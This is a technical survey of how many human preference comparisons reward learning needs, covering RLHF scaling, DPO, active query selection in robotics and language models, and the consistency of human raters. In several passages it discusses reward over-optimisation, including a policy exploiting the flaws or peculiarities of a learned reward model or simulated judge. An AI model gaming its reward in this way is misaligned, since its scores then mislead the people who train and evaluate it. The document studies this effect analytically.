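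Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the gain in true reward followed the curve

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where a measures how quickly the true reward rises at first, and b how quickly errors in the learned reward take over. The peak is at d = a/(2b), with a height of a²/(4b). If a = 1 and b = 0.2, the best policy is at d = 2.5 and gains 1.25. If a better reward model halves b, both numbers double. The team fitted the curve on samples of up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. For reinforcement learning, log d replaces the second d. A penalty on KL divergence had the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the true reward at a given divergence.

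Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons raised the true reward and reduced over-optimisation, but they found no simple formula for the effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. The team cautions that some of its other results contradict the finding that larger models need just as many comparisons as smaller ones to do much better than chance. Repeating the same data four times didn't help, but using four times as much new data helped a lot.

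In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose a formula for how reward grows with the number of comparisons, M. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the simulated rater and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest true reward that best-of-n sampling reached rose linearly with √(log M). On this curve, going from 1,000 to 10,000 comparisons improves the reward as much as going from 10,000 to about 140,000. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

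The formula comes from a simple model in which the true rewards of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which a fraction p are suitable for any one prompt. A policy can't gain more than the best of those responses offers, and Aouad and colleagues prove that its expected gain is at most

$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

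where K is the allowed KL divergence. With 10,000 comparisons and p = 0.01, about 200 compared responses suit each prompt, and the limit is about 3.3σ. Allowing more divergence than about log(pM) then brings no benefit and risks over-optimisation.

This limit applies to any method that uses the comparisons, including direct training. But because the rewards are independent, comparing some responses gives no information about the others. The theory therefore leaves out the main way a reward model might save comparisons. The experiments also chose among or reweighted responses from a fixed policy instead of training a new one.

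Avoiding a reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained Pythia models of three sizes on the summarisation task, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions. As the policies moved further from the reference, their win rates rose and then fell. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted for reinforcement learning also fitted these results well. With a weak penalty, most runs did best after a quarter of the comparisons and got worse as they trained on the rest. The smallest model degraded almost immediately. One of the variants, IPO, was less affected; it aims for a fixed margin between the chosen and rejected responses instead of continuing to push them apart.

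Accuracy on pairs also doesn't guarantee a good policy. Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between the accuracy of a DPO policy's implied reward on pairs and the win rate of its summaries. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports that policies trained on fixed pairs classified pairs better but generated worse responses than policies trained on their own fresh output. It also found that neither the coverage nor the quality of the fixed data explained the difference on its own.

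### An experiment that would settle the dispute

The missing measurement is how many human comparisons each route needs to reach the same quality. An experiment could train both routes on nested sets of, say, 1,000, 3,000, 10,000, 30,000 and 100,000 comparisons, with the same starting model and equal tuning effort. Each route would have to stop training at its own best point, since over-optimisation would otherwise distort the results, and any human comparisons used to find that point would have to count towards the total. New human raters would then compare the final policies. If DPO needed 30,000 comparisons to match what the two-stage route achieved with 10,000, the reward model would have saved two-thirds of them.

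Two more versions could help identify the cause. In the first, the DPO policy's implied reward would label fresh responses for further training. If that closed the gap, the benefit would come from training on fresh responses, and a separate reward model would be unnecessary. In the second, people would compare fresh responses from the DPO policy as it trained, with the total number of comparisons unchanged. If judging is easier to learn than acting, the two-stage route should still lead, and by more on long responses than on short ones.

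## How many comparisons control and robotics tasks have needed

Published comparison counts for the same simulated task can differ by a factor of 500. In 2026, three teams trained a robot arm to open a drawer in the Meta-World benchmark, with a program answering the comparisons. Yang, Hu and colleagues used 10 comparisons (*OPRIDE*), Taranovic and colleagues used 500, and Nabail, Cheng and colleagues used up to 5,000 (*UBP2*).

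| | Comparisons | Steps per clip | Total steps shown | Behaviour available before the first question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 10 | 50 | 1,000 | 1,000 recorded runs, 50 of them from a hand-written controller with added noise | 69, where a random policy scores 0 and an expert 100 |
| Taranovic and colleagues | 500 | 64 | 64,000 | Clips from four policies, ranging from poor to very good | 75% success at the peak of training |
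| Nabail and colleagues | 5,000 | 10 | 100,000 | None | 78% success, averaged over the whole of training |

The results use different measures, so they don't show which method is best. Most of the difference in counts comes from what the learner had before the first question. By the counting limit, ten yes-or-no answers are far too few to specify how an arm should move. They can only help the learner pick out good behaviour that somebody has already recorded. The 500 and 5,000 comparisons differ by less than a factor of two in steps shown, because the 5,000 used shorter clips.

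### Exploring first and reusing experience

Early comparisons are often wasted because an untrained policy does little worth comparing. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) therefore lets the robot explore before anyone compares clips. While exploring, it receives an artificial reward for reaching states far from those it has already visited, so even the first clips show varied movement.

PEBBLE also stores the robot's past steps and recalculates their rewards whenever new answers change the reward model, so the policy can learn from the updated rewards without another run. This reduces the number of runs needed. It reduces the number of comparisons only indirectly, because the policy improves sooner and later questions concern better behaviour.

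Lee and colleagues report that a person using their method, PEBBLE, taught Hopper to backflip with 50 comparisons, whereas a backflip in 2017 took 900. PEBBLE also used a newer learning algorithm, and there is no common measure of how good the two backflips were, so we can't attribute the whole difference to exploration and relabelling.

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) adds two ways to get more training data from the same answers. When the reward model predicts with high confidence which of two unlabelled clips the rater would prefer, SURF uses that prediction as a training label, called a *pseudo-label*. It also cuts slightly shorter pieces out of clips the rater has compared and trains on them with the rater's original answer, assuming it still holds. Park and colleagues report that SURF outperformed PEBBLE with the same number of comparisons on many locomotion and manipulation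 tasks.

A pseudo-label comes from the reward model, so it adds no information about the rater's preferences. Cutting a few frames from either end of a clip is safe if they don't affect which clip the rater would prefer, but the last frames of a backflip may show whether the robot landed on its feet.

### Models learned in advance

A reward model can also be trained on related tasks and then adapted to a new one with a few comparisons. Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, report that this reduced the comparisons needed for new Meta-World tasks by a factor of 20, and they also used it on a real robot arm. The factor doesn't count the labelled data from the earlier tasks, so the saving applies to someone who already has that data or will train on many similar tasks.

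Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, instead learn a model of the environment, which predicts the next state from the current state and action. The system can then simulate a sequence of actions and show the resulting clip to a person without running the robot. To choose actions, it simulates many sequences, keeps those that the reward model scores highest, generates similar ones, and repeats. The sequences improve from round to round, so this process already produces a varied supply of clips to compare.

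The environment model also lets the system produce comparisons without a rater. The system first learns to imitate a few human demonstrations, which need not be very good. It then runs the imitation inside the model, replacing some of the actions with random ones, and treats runs with less randomness as better. For example, a run with 10% random actions is preferred to one with 50%. Liu and colleagues report that their method needed far fewer runs in the environment than methods without such a model. Learning the model can take a lot of data, though the same model can be used for many users with different preferences. If the model is inaccurate, the rater might also see a movement that the robot can't perform.

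### Volume removal and mutual information

The techniques so far don't specify which pairs to show. *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) introduced a rule for choosing them, called *volume removal*, for rewards with a few weights. It extends the geometric idea of cutting a wedge in half to raters who make mistakes. Let p be the chance that the first clip wins under one candidate set of weights, and let E be the average over all remaining candidates. If the first clip wins, the answer removes a share E[1 − p] of the candidates' total probability, and if the second wins, it removes E[p]. The rule picks the pair for which the smaller of these two shares is largest.

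The newer *mutual information* rule measures how much an answer is expected to reveal about the reward:

$$I = H(\mathbb{E}[p]) - \mathbb{E}[H(p)]$$

Here H is the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, which is 1 bit at p = 0.5 and zero when the answer is certain. The first term measures how unsure the learner is about the answer. The second term subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the learner knew the reward, because the rater is inconsistent.

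Suppose two sets of weights are equally likely:

| Pair | Chance that the first clip wins, first weights | Chance that the first clip wins, second weights | Volume removal | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical clips | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Opposite predictions | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Partly different predictions | 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

Volume removal gives two identical clips the highest possible score, although the answer would be a coin toss. Mutual information gives them zero.

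In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) tested mutual information in a simulation of people using assistive devices such as exoskeletons. Each device setting produces eight outcomes for the user, such as the energy spent walking, and a hidden reward depends on these outcomes. In each round, the system runs a new setting and the simulated user compares it with the previous one. The system has to learn both how settings affect outcomes and how the user values those outcomes.

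Mutual information may therefore pick a setting because its predicted outcome would make an informative comparison, but the real outcome may be different. Park and Collins propose a one-step lookahead rule. For each candidate setting, the rule updates both models as if each possible outcome and answer had occurred, then calculates how much uncertainty would remain about a group of other settings for which the user's preference is still in doubt.

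Across 30 simulated users, choosing questions at random took 958 comparisons to reduce the error in predicting preferences to 10%. Choosing them by mutual information took 563, and the boundary-seeking rule took 413. At the two minutes per comparison that Park and Collins assume, users would wear the device for about 32, 19 and 14 hours, respectively. The saving comes from better questions, since the learner had no prior data and each question required one run under every rule.

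The counts depend heavily on the test, which deliberately included many near-ties. When the two options differed at least moderately, the boundary-seeking rule reached 10% error after about 50 comparisons. Mutual information lost its advantage as the number of outcomes grew, and at the highest number tested it needed more comparisons than random questions. Park and Collins suggest that it tended to select questions about parts of the outcome space where the candidate rewards disagreed only because there was so little data.

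Better predictions also didn't always produce better device settings. After 1,000 comparisons, the boundary-seeking rule and mutual information led to about equally good settings when every setting was allowed. The boundary-seeking rule did better only when Park and Collins restricted some of the controls, as new hardware might. They have not yet tested the system on people.

### Ten questions about recorded behaviour

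OPRIDE chooses pairs from a fixed dataset, so it needs no runs while the rater is answering. Its rule, like the expected utility of selection, is meant to avoid questions whose answers wouldn't change the policy, such as which of two dead ends is worse.

The system trains two reward models on the answers so far, then trains a value function on each, which estimates the long-run reward from any state. It asks about the pair of clips that maximises

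$$\left| \left(V_1(\tau_1) - V_2(\tau_1)\right) - \left(V_1(\tau_2) - V_2(\tau_2)\right) \right|$$

Suppose the first value function gives the two clips 8 and 3, and the second gives them 4 and 6. The score is |(8 − 4) − (3 − 6)| = 7, and the human's answer will show which function ranks the clips correctly. If the second function gave them 4 and −1, the score would be zero, because both functions would rate the first clip 5 higher than the second.

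OPRIDE also makes the final policy more cautious. For the 30% of steps where the value estimates vary most, it lowers the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.7, so uncertain future rewards count for less.

On seven Meta-World tasks, Yang and colleagues changed only how the system chose its questions, keeping this caution and the budget of ten comparisons fixed. The average score was 58 with random questions, 57 with questions chosen because the reward models disagreed, and 83 with questions chosen by OPRIDE's rule. Choosing by disagreement was worse than random on four of the seven tasks. Two tasks, inserting a peg and sweeping, account for about two-thirds of OPRIDE's gain over random questions.

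This is the clearest evidence that better questions can help a lot, but the dataset makes random questions unusually poor. Only 5% of the runs came from the hand-written controller, and the rest took random actions most of the time. If ten pairs are drawn evenly from such a dataset, there is a 36% chance that none of the 20 clips comes from the controller's runs. Random questions would waste fewer answers if the dataset contained more good behaviour.

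An algorithm can also score almost as high from the dataset alone as it does with comparisons. On an object-pushing task, the same learning algorithm scored 57.5 with a reward of zero everywhere and 59.1 with ten well-chosen comparisons. On a sweeping task, however, the scores were 29 and 79. The pushing result is puzzling because training on a zero reward should amount to imitating the dataset, yet Yang and colleagues list a score of just 1.2 for imitation on that task.

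More comparisons helped mostly at first. On a hammering task, the score rose from 50 with 10 comparisons to 76 with 20 and 79 with 30, but reached only 80 with 100. Similarly, OPRIDE's theoretical error bound is the sum of two terms, one that shrinks with more comparisons and one that shrinks only with more recorded behaviour, so more comparisons can't make up for a poor dataset.

### Planning towards uncertainty

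UBP2 starts without any data. It learns a reward model, a model of the environment and a value function at the same time, and keeps several versions of each. To choose an action, it simulates sequences of 7 or 11 steps and scores each one by its predicted reward plus a bonus for uncertainty. Many online algorithms use such a bonus, and UBP2 bases it on the uncertainty in all three models. Once the comparisons run out, it switches to an ordinary learned policy.

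Nabail and colleagues tested UBP2 on ten Meta-World tasks, with a million steps in the environment and between 500 and 10,000 comparisons per task. A program answered the comparisons. UBP2's success rate averaged 76% over training, compared with 61% for RUNE and 62% for Meta-Reward-Net, two 2022 methods that don't learn a model of the environment.

UBP2 averaged 63% with all its uncertainty bonuses and its question-choosing rule switched off, so learning a model of the environment brought almost no benefit by itself. Adding the bonuses raised the average to 69%, and adding the rule raised it to 76%. About half of the gain therefore came from exploring better and half from asking better questions. These figures show that UBP2 learns faster from a fixed number of comparisons, but not how many comparisons it would save at equal quality.

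The rule scores a pair of clips by averaging the reward models' predicted chances that the first clip wins, then adding the standard deviation. Oddly, if three models give 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85, the pair scores 0.94, but if they give 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, it scores only 0.83, even though a human's answer would settle a real disagreement in the second case. Nabail and colleagues describe the rule as favouring clips with high predicted reward, but the formula depends only on the difference between the two clips, so two excellent clips can score as low as two terrible ones. The rule may work by exposing cases where the models are confident but wrong.

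It did better than two standard rules on difficult tasks. On the door-opening task, choosing the pairs whose answers were most uncertain gave an average success rate of 0.1%, while UBP2 without its own rule reached 69%. The exact figures are unreliable because each setting had only a few runs, but a gap this large suggests that a poor rule for choosing pairs can greatly lower the success rate.

UBP2's advantage also depends on how well it can model the environment. When a simulated running robot had to learn from camera images instead of joint positions, a method with no environment model did better.

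### Learning from whole clips

PAWS imitates whole clips, so it doesn't have to assign credit to single steps. Suppose the learned advantages of a two-step clip correctly add up to 2. The model could have given the steps 2 and 0, 0 and 2, or 1 and 1, and all three would fit the rater's answers equally well. A method that weights each step by e raised to its own advantage would imitate the first step 7.4 times as strongly as the second in the first case, and the reverse in the second. PAWS uses the total, which is the same in all three cases.

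Taranovic and colleagues compared the two approaches on ten Meta-World tasks, using two kinds of network for the advantages:

| | 50 comparisons | 500 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, ignoring the answers' advantages | 46% | 57% |
| Weights for single steps | 40% and 44% | 67% and 63% |
| Weights for whole clips (PAWS) | 51% and 52% | 78% and 78% |

With 50 comparisons, single-step weights did worse than plain imitation, and PAWS beat it by only about five points. Imitation itself improved with 500 comparisons, presumably because the larger set included more clips, so part of the gain from 50 to 500 came from more recorded behaviour.

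The whole-clip method suits this data because each clip came from one policy and had fairly even quality. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better when good and bad actions alternate within a clip. The policies that produced the clips were checkpoints from ordinary reinforcement learning, so a numeric reward had already shaped the behaviour that PAWS learned from.

### Tests with people, and results by task

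Two of the 2026 methods have also been tested with human answers. Taranovic and colleagues asked ten people for 50 comparisons each on two tasks and trained a separate policy on each person's answers. PAWS reached 56% or 57% success at pressing a button, depending on the network, compared with 55% for the best earlier method and 45% for imitation. At opening a door, it reached 82% or 86%, compared with 77% for the best earlier method and 74% for imitation. Its advantage over the best earlier method is therefore clear only for the door.

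Yang and colleagues recruited 15 people with gaming experience, who each made 50 comparisons for each of five Atari games. OPRIDE had the highest score on all five, including 257 on Breakout, where the next best method scored 154. Yang and colleagues don't say whether they pooled the answers, so each policy may have learned from 50 comparisons or from 750. The test also had no version with random questions, so it doesn't show how much the choice of questions helped.

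| Task | Comparisons | Who answered | What else the learner had | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robots (Christiano and colleagues) | 700 | Program | Its own runs | Nearly matched training on the true reward |
| Peg insertion (Yang and colleagues) | 10 | Program | Recorded runs, 5% from a good controller | 79, where an expert scores 100 |
| Peg insertion (Taranovic and colleagues) | 500 | Program | Clips from four policies | 82% success |
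| Sweeping into a hole (Yang and colleagues) | 10 | Program | Recorded runs, 5% from a good controller | 72, where an expert scores 100 |
| Sweeping into a hole (Taranovic and colleagues) | 500 | Program | Clips from four policies | 74% success |
| Sweeping into a hole (Nabail and colleagues) | 5,000 | Program | A million steps of its own | 36% success, averaged over training |
| Door opening (Taranovic and colleagues) | 50 | One person per policy | Recorded clips | 82% or 86% success |
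| Door opening (Nabail and colleagues) | 2,000 | Program | A million steps of its own | 71% success, averaged over training |
| Hammering (Nabail and colleagues) | 10,000 | Program | A million steps of its own | 30% success, averaged over training |
| Assistive device (Park and Collins) | 413 | Program | One run per comparison | 10% error in predicting preferences |

Only the 2017 row compares the result with training the same system on the true reward. The three Meta-World papers mainly compare their methods with other preference-based methods or with imitation, so a low score could mean either that there were too few answers or that the task is hard for the learning algorithm even with a perfect reward.

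Independent replications are also scarce. The closest substitutes are teams' reruns of their rivals' methods, which can give conflicting results. Yang and colleagues tested contrastive preference learning and Preference Transformer, whose reward model reads a whole clip at once, on ten Meta-World tasks. Contrastive preference learning averaged 57 and Preference Transformer averaged 31. Taranovic and colleagues used 50 comparisons and a different mix of tasks and recorded behaviour, and Preference Transformer did better in their tests, with 50% success against 43% for contrastive preference learning.

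## How many comparisons language models have needed

Training a language model on comparisons is simpler in some ways than training a robot, because each response counts as a single choice and the model can write reasonable responses before this training begins. But reading two responses takes longer than watching two short clips. At two minutes per comparison, 20,000 comparisons take 667 hours, and 200,000 take more than three years of full-time work.

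Developers also measure success differently, usually by the trained model's win rate against some opponent, such as the same model before training. A win rate measures improvement but not the distance from the best possible policy, because nobody knows the best response to most prompts. Even with a simulated rater, the highest-scoring text may exploit the rater's flaws. Experiments with language models therefore rarely test whether a policy is near-optimal in the theorems' sense.

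### From 5,000 comparisons to over a million

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) used 5,000 human judgements to change the style in which a model continued a text, and 60,000 to train it to summarise. For each judgement, a person picked the best of four responses. *Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback* (2020) used about 65,000 comparisons of summaries. For InstructGPT in 2022, OpenAI's raters ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four responses contains 6 pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the total was between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs, though many of these can be inferred from others in the same ranking. In 2023, Meta reported collecting more than 1.4 million comparisons for its Llama 2 models.

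These numbers show how many comparisons developers chose to collect, which may be far more or fewer than they needed. To find the number needed, someone has to vary the amount of data and measure the result.

Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, trained more than 20 models with 9 to 200 billion parameters to study this kind of scaling. They trained the policy on more than 200,000 prompts, using a reward model to score its responses. Results on mathematics and programming tests improved quickly and then levelled off, although the learned reward kept rising. Asghari and colleagues cite this work as evidence that much more preference data brings only insignificant gains, but the extra prompts came with no new human comparisons, so the experiment doesn't show whether more comparisons would have helped.

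Hou and colleagues' reward model improved with more training data. They trained it on solutions to up to 11,000 mathematics questions, then tested how well it picked the best of 4 or 64 new solutions. For the same total number of training solutions, it was better to have more questions. For example, five solutions to each of 11,000 questions worked better than forty to each of an eighth as many. But the labels marked solutions as right or wrong, so they weren't preference comparisons.

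*Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that raising the share of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50% lowered performance, and suggests that good training prompts are scarce. This result also concerns prompts for the policy, and experiments with simulated raters provide better evidence on comparisons. In the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, adding comparisons kept helping up to 300,000, but by less and less.

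### Four ways to collect 200,000 answers

In March 2026, Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that a different way of collecting comparisons lets a model learn much more from each one. They started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had been trained on example responses but not on comparisons. They had 200,000 training prompts on subjects such as writing, coding, mathematics and science, and asked for one comparison per prompt.

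All the answers came from a simulated rater, a reward model trained on real human feedback and built on Gemini 1.5 Pro, a much larger language model. For each pair, it scored both responses and chose one at random, with probabilities given by the Bradley–Terry model.

The team compared four methods:

| Method | What the rater compares | When training happens |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two random responses from the starting model | Once, after all the answers are in |
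| Periodic | Two random responses from the latest policy | Every 25,600 comparisons, starting again from the original models with all the answers so far |
| Online | Two random responses out of 16 from the current policy | After every 64 comparisons, in small steps |
| Information-directed | The pair out of 16 whose outcome is most uncertain | After every 64 comparisons, in small steps |

All four methods use a separate reward model and similar rules for updating the policy. Periodic training would improve with shorter periods, but each period requires training both models again. The online method avoids this retraining by adjusting the existing models.

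### Stopping online training from collapsing

To train the policy, the system takes two responses, Y and Y′, and asks the reward model for the probability that Y would win. It then changes the log-probability of Y with strength

$$P(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

and does the same for Y′ with the order reversed. A penalty also pulls the policy towards a running average of its own recent parameters, which limits sudden changes.

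A response with an 80% chance of winning gets a signal of +0.3, and its rival gets −0.3. Asghari and colleagues found that online training with signals like these improved for a while and then collapsed. Going back to an earlier version of the policy or lowering the learning rate avoided the collapse but gave worse results. They instead added a small positive number ε, which they call an *affirmative nudge*, to both signals. If ε is 0.05, the signals become +0.35 and −0.25.

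This improvement is surprising because adding a constant to every signal normally makes no difference on average in this type of algorithm. A policy can't make all its responses more probable at once, so the effects cancel over many samples. Here they don't cancel because the system samples from only the five most probable tokens at each point in a response. The constant therefore shifts probability towards those tokens and away from the others. This may keep the policy from drifting into strange text that it never samples during training, but the experiments don't establish why the constant helps.

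### Choosing the most uncertain of 120 pairs

The information-directed method uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose which pair to show the rater. To measure that uncertainty, Asghari and colleagues attached an ensemble of 100 members to the main reward network. Each member includes a fixed network with random weights and a second network that learns from the rater's answers. The fixed networks make the members disagree at first, and training removes that disagreement only for responses similar to those already compared. Because all the members share the main network, they add less than 5% to its parameter count.

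For each prompt, the policy generates 16 responses, which make 120 pairs. Each member of the ensemble predicts the chance that one response in a pair would beat the other, and the system shows the rater the pair for which these predictions vary most. In one example, the task was to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The predictions varied least for "Positive." against "Positive sentiment.", where a comparison would provide little useful information, and most for "positive" against "Neutral.", where it would show which reading the rater prefers.

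Christiano and colleagues used a similar rule that sometimes did worse than choosing pairs at random, but their ensemble had only three members, which gives a much rougher estimate of uncertainty.

### The measured gain and the projected one

The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. This tenfold reduction was measured with one starting model and one simulated rater.

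Asghari and colleagues also project that a million comparisons would match a billion offline ones, a thousandfold saving. For this they fitted a curve to each method's win rate after n comparisons:

$$w(n) = 1 - 0.5 \left( \frac{n}{a} \right)^{-b}$$

Here a is the number of comparisons at which the curve reaches 50%, and b determines how fast the loss rate falls. Each tenfold increase in comparisons divides the loss rate by 10^b. If b = 0.3, each tenfold increase roughly halves it, from 20% to 10% and then to 5%.

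The saving grows with n because b is larger for the information-directed method. Under the projection, a 50-fold increase in that method's comparisons, from 20,000 to a million, is equivalent to a 5,000-fold increase offline, from 200,000 to a billion. Since log 5,000/log 50 ≈ 2.2, b must be about 2.2 times as large as for offline training. The projection is very sensitive to this ratio. With the same tenfold saving at 20,000 comparisons, the saving at a million would be about 230-fold if the ratio were 1.8 and about 70-fold if it were 1.5, instead of 1,000-fold.

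The projection also requires the offline curve to hold up to one billion comparisons, 5,000 times the 200,000 in the experiment. The formula assumes that both methods eventually win every comparison. If the information-directed method levels off below 100%, the saving will be smaller than projected. If offline training levels off at a lower win rate than the information-directed method reaches, no number of offline comparisons will be enough to match that method, and the ratio will be meaningless.

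A thousandfold reduction in comparisons may also correspond to a modest difference in quality. If the gain in reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, as Aouad and colleagues found for responses from a fixed policy, going from 200,000 to a billion would raise the gain by only about 30%. Their upper limit assumes that the pairs are chosen without information about the rewards, so it doesn't apply to online methods, which use earlier answers to choose the next pairs.

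### Online collection or better pairs?

Asghari and colleagues write that online collection and choosing pairs each bring "enormous gains", but they show the win rates only as curves and don't give separate figures for the two benefits. According to *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, periodic and plain online training both helped but still did less well than the information-directed method.

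The difference between plain online and information-directed training shows fairly well how much choosing pairs adds, because the only other change, a more complex final stage in the reward model, did not help the other methods. The difference between offline and online training is harder to interpret. The online method compares fresh responses, but it also uses the nudge and trains the policy on the best and worst of 16 responses and on a second batch of prompts that the rater never sees. Some of its advantage may come from these changes. How the total gain divides between the two differences also depends on the win rate chosen for the measurement, because the curves have different slopes.

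Asghari and colleagues say that earlier active methods, tested on a narrower range of prompts, reduced the number of comparisons needed by a factor of two to five. In an earlier paper, *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024) chose pairs of responses by *double Thompson sampling*, which draws two plausible reward models at random and compares the response that each rates highest. They reported good results with far fewer comparisons, but updated only the reward model and left the language model unchanged.

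### Exploration bonuses

Another approach changes the policy so that it produces more informative responses. *Exploratory preference optimisation* (XPO) adds a term to the DPO objective that favours potentially high-reward responses outside the existing data. COPO, a related method, gives a larger bonus to kinds of responses that have rarely appeared so far.

Zhang and colleagues argue that many such bonuses are hard to estimate from limited data, so a policy may stop producing a good type of response after it happens to lose a few comparisons. Their method, DEPO, assigns each pair of responses an uncertainty that shrinks as past comparisons cover the features in which the two differ.

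In the practical version, this uncertainty, b, enters the training objective through the term

$$\sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y' \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y' \mid x)} + b \right)$$

where y′ is one of the two compared responses. Training raises the probability of y′ most strongly when the expression in brackets is near zero. Suppose the policy has made a response so much less probable that the first part is −2. Raising b from 0 to 2 increases the slope of the curve from 0.10 to 0.25, so training pulls the response back more strongly. But if the response still has its original probability, the same change lowers the slope from 0.25 to 0.10. The bonus therefore mainly rescues responses that the policy has neglected.

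### Results from other active methods

Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026), in *AERO*, tested a version of COPO against several other methods. Their own method, AERO, generates 20 responses to each prompt and has each member of an ensemble vote for the best one. It asks the rater only about prompts on which the votes are split, and uses the ensemble's predictions to label pairs for the rest. SEA, an earlier method, also trains on both the rater's answers and an ensemble's labels, but doesn't choose prompts this way.

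Before training, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters had a reported win rate of 29.7% on AlpacaEval 2, a standard test that uses a language model as the judge and adjusts for length.

| Method | First checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Online DPO, random pairs | 37.0% after 12,800 comparisons | 40.5% after 38,400 |
| COPO | 38.6% after 12,800 | 38.9% after 38,400 |
| SEA | 40.6% after 9,300 | 44.4% after 27,300 |
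| AERO | 40.6% after 6,600 | 44.4% after 18,300 |

SEA matched the final result of online DPO with about a quarter of the comparisons, and AERO with about a sixth. These savings are close to the two- to fivefold range, but each figure comes from a single run. On a 1-billion-parameter model, the final scores of AERO, SEA and COPO were too close to tell apart. Some of the saving also comes from the extra pairs that the ensemble labels. To isolate the effect of choosing prompts, Singhal and colleagues sent the same share of prompts to the rater at random. Random selection did worse than AERO in all three paired runs, so choosing the prompts helped.

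In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found almost no benefit from choosing comparisons actively. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, selecting pairs either at random or by an active rule. The rule picks the prompts on which the policy's responses vary most, then the response pairs with the largest gap in the policy's implicit reward. It rarely improved win rates over random selection and made each training cycle about 20 times as long. It was useful mainly for one small model, where it prevented the severe damage that random selection sometimes did to general abilities.

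This result is a reason for caution about active querying in general, but it doesn't test the DeepMind method. The rule Oh and colleagues used gives priority to pairs that the policy already ranks with confidence, whereas the information-directed method selects pairs on which its reward models disagree.

However, choosing pairs with a large predicted difference in quality can work well when the candidates vary more. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) drew responses from 30 language models instead of from the policy in training. Its two rules for finding such pairs did better than random selection, and better than a rule much like DeepMind's that selects only for uncertainty. The paper reports matching or beating standard datasets with as little as a sixth of the labelled data. In such a mixed pool, pairs with a large gap reliably contain a good response and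 a poor one, and the policy can learn to imitate the good one. When one policy writes all the candidates, the gaps are smaller and predictions of which response is better are less reliable.

### No test with people yet

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the DeepMind result or a test of the method with human raters. Singhal and colleagues cite the paper but did not run its method. An exact replication would be difficult because Asghari and colleagues used internal prompts and deliberately described only the main features of their algorithms.

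The other experiments on active methods described here also used reward models or language models as raters. The Weekly Salt considers the DeepMind result solid within its simulation but doubts that the same scaling would hold with human raters, other prompts or stronger starting models. The simulated rater makes the task easier because its answers follow the same Bradley–Terry formula that the reward model assumes. The same rater also judged the final win rates, so a policy that learned to exploit its peculiarities would have scored higher, and the method that learned fastest might also have found those peculiarities fastest.

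A test with people would have to collect answers in batches of 64 and update the models after each batch, which means about 310 rounds for 20,000 comparisons.

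## How far real human answers fit the assumed model

In most of the experiments above, a program answered the comparisons, either by the Bradley–Terry formula or by always picking the option with the higher reward. People don't follow either rule exactly. The formula allows for mistakes, so mistakes alone only raise the number of comparisons needed. It is a bigger problem if answers depend on something other than the difference in score, such as the wording of a request or a guess about what happens after a clip ends, because collecting more answers of the same kind won't correct the resulting error.

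### How often people repeat their own answers

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how language models should use what they remember about a user, people compared pairs of responses. Three days later, ten of them repeated 75 of the comparisons and preferred the same response 68% of the time. When they had first called a response "slightly better", they chose it again in 17 of 29 cases (59%). Random choices would match at least that often nearly a quarter of the time. In the other 46 cases, they repeated their choice 74% of the time. This fits the Bradley–Terry model, in which answers are least reliable for close pairs.

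The repeat rate understates a rater's reliability, because either of her two answers may be the slip. If she gives her usual answer with probability p, she repeats herself with probability p² + (1 − p)². A repeat rate of 68% therefore corresponds to p = 80%, and 59% to about 71%. (This treats each question as a choice between two answers, although the scale also included "about the same".)

Suppose several raters, each right with probability p, judge the same pair and the majority decides. By Hoeffding's inequality, 95% confidence that the majority is right takes

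$$n = \frac{\ln 20}{2\,(p - 1/2)^2}$$

answers. That is 17 if p = 80%, 38 if p = 70% and 150 if p = 60%. Exact counts are less than half as large but grow at nearly the same rate. Losing ten points of accuracy therefore roughly doubles the cost at first and then quadruples it.

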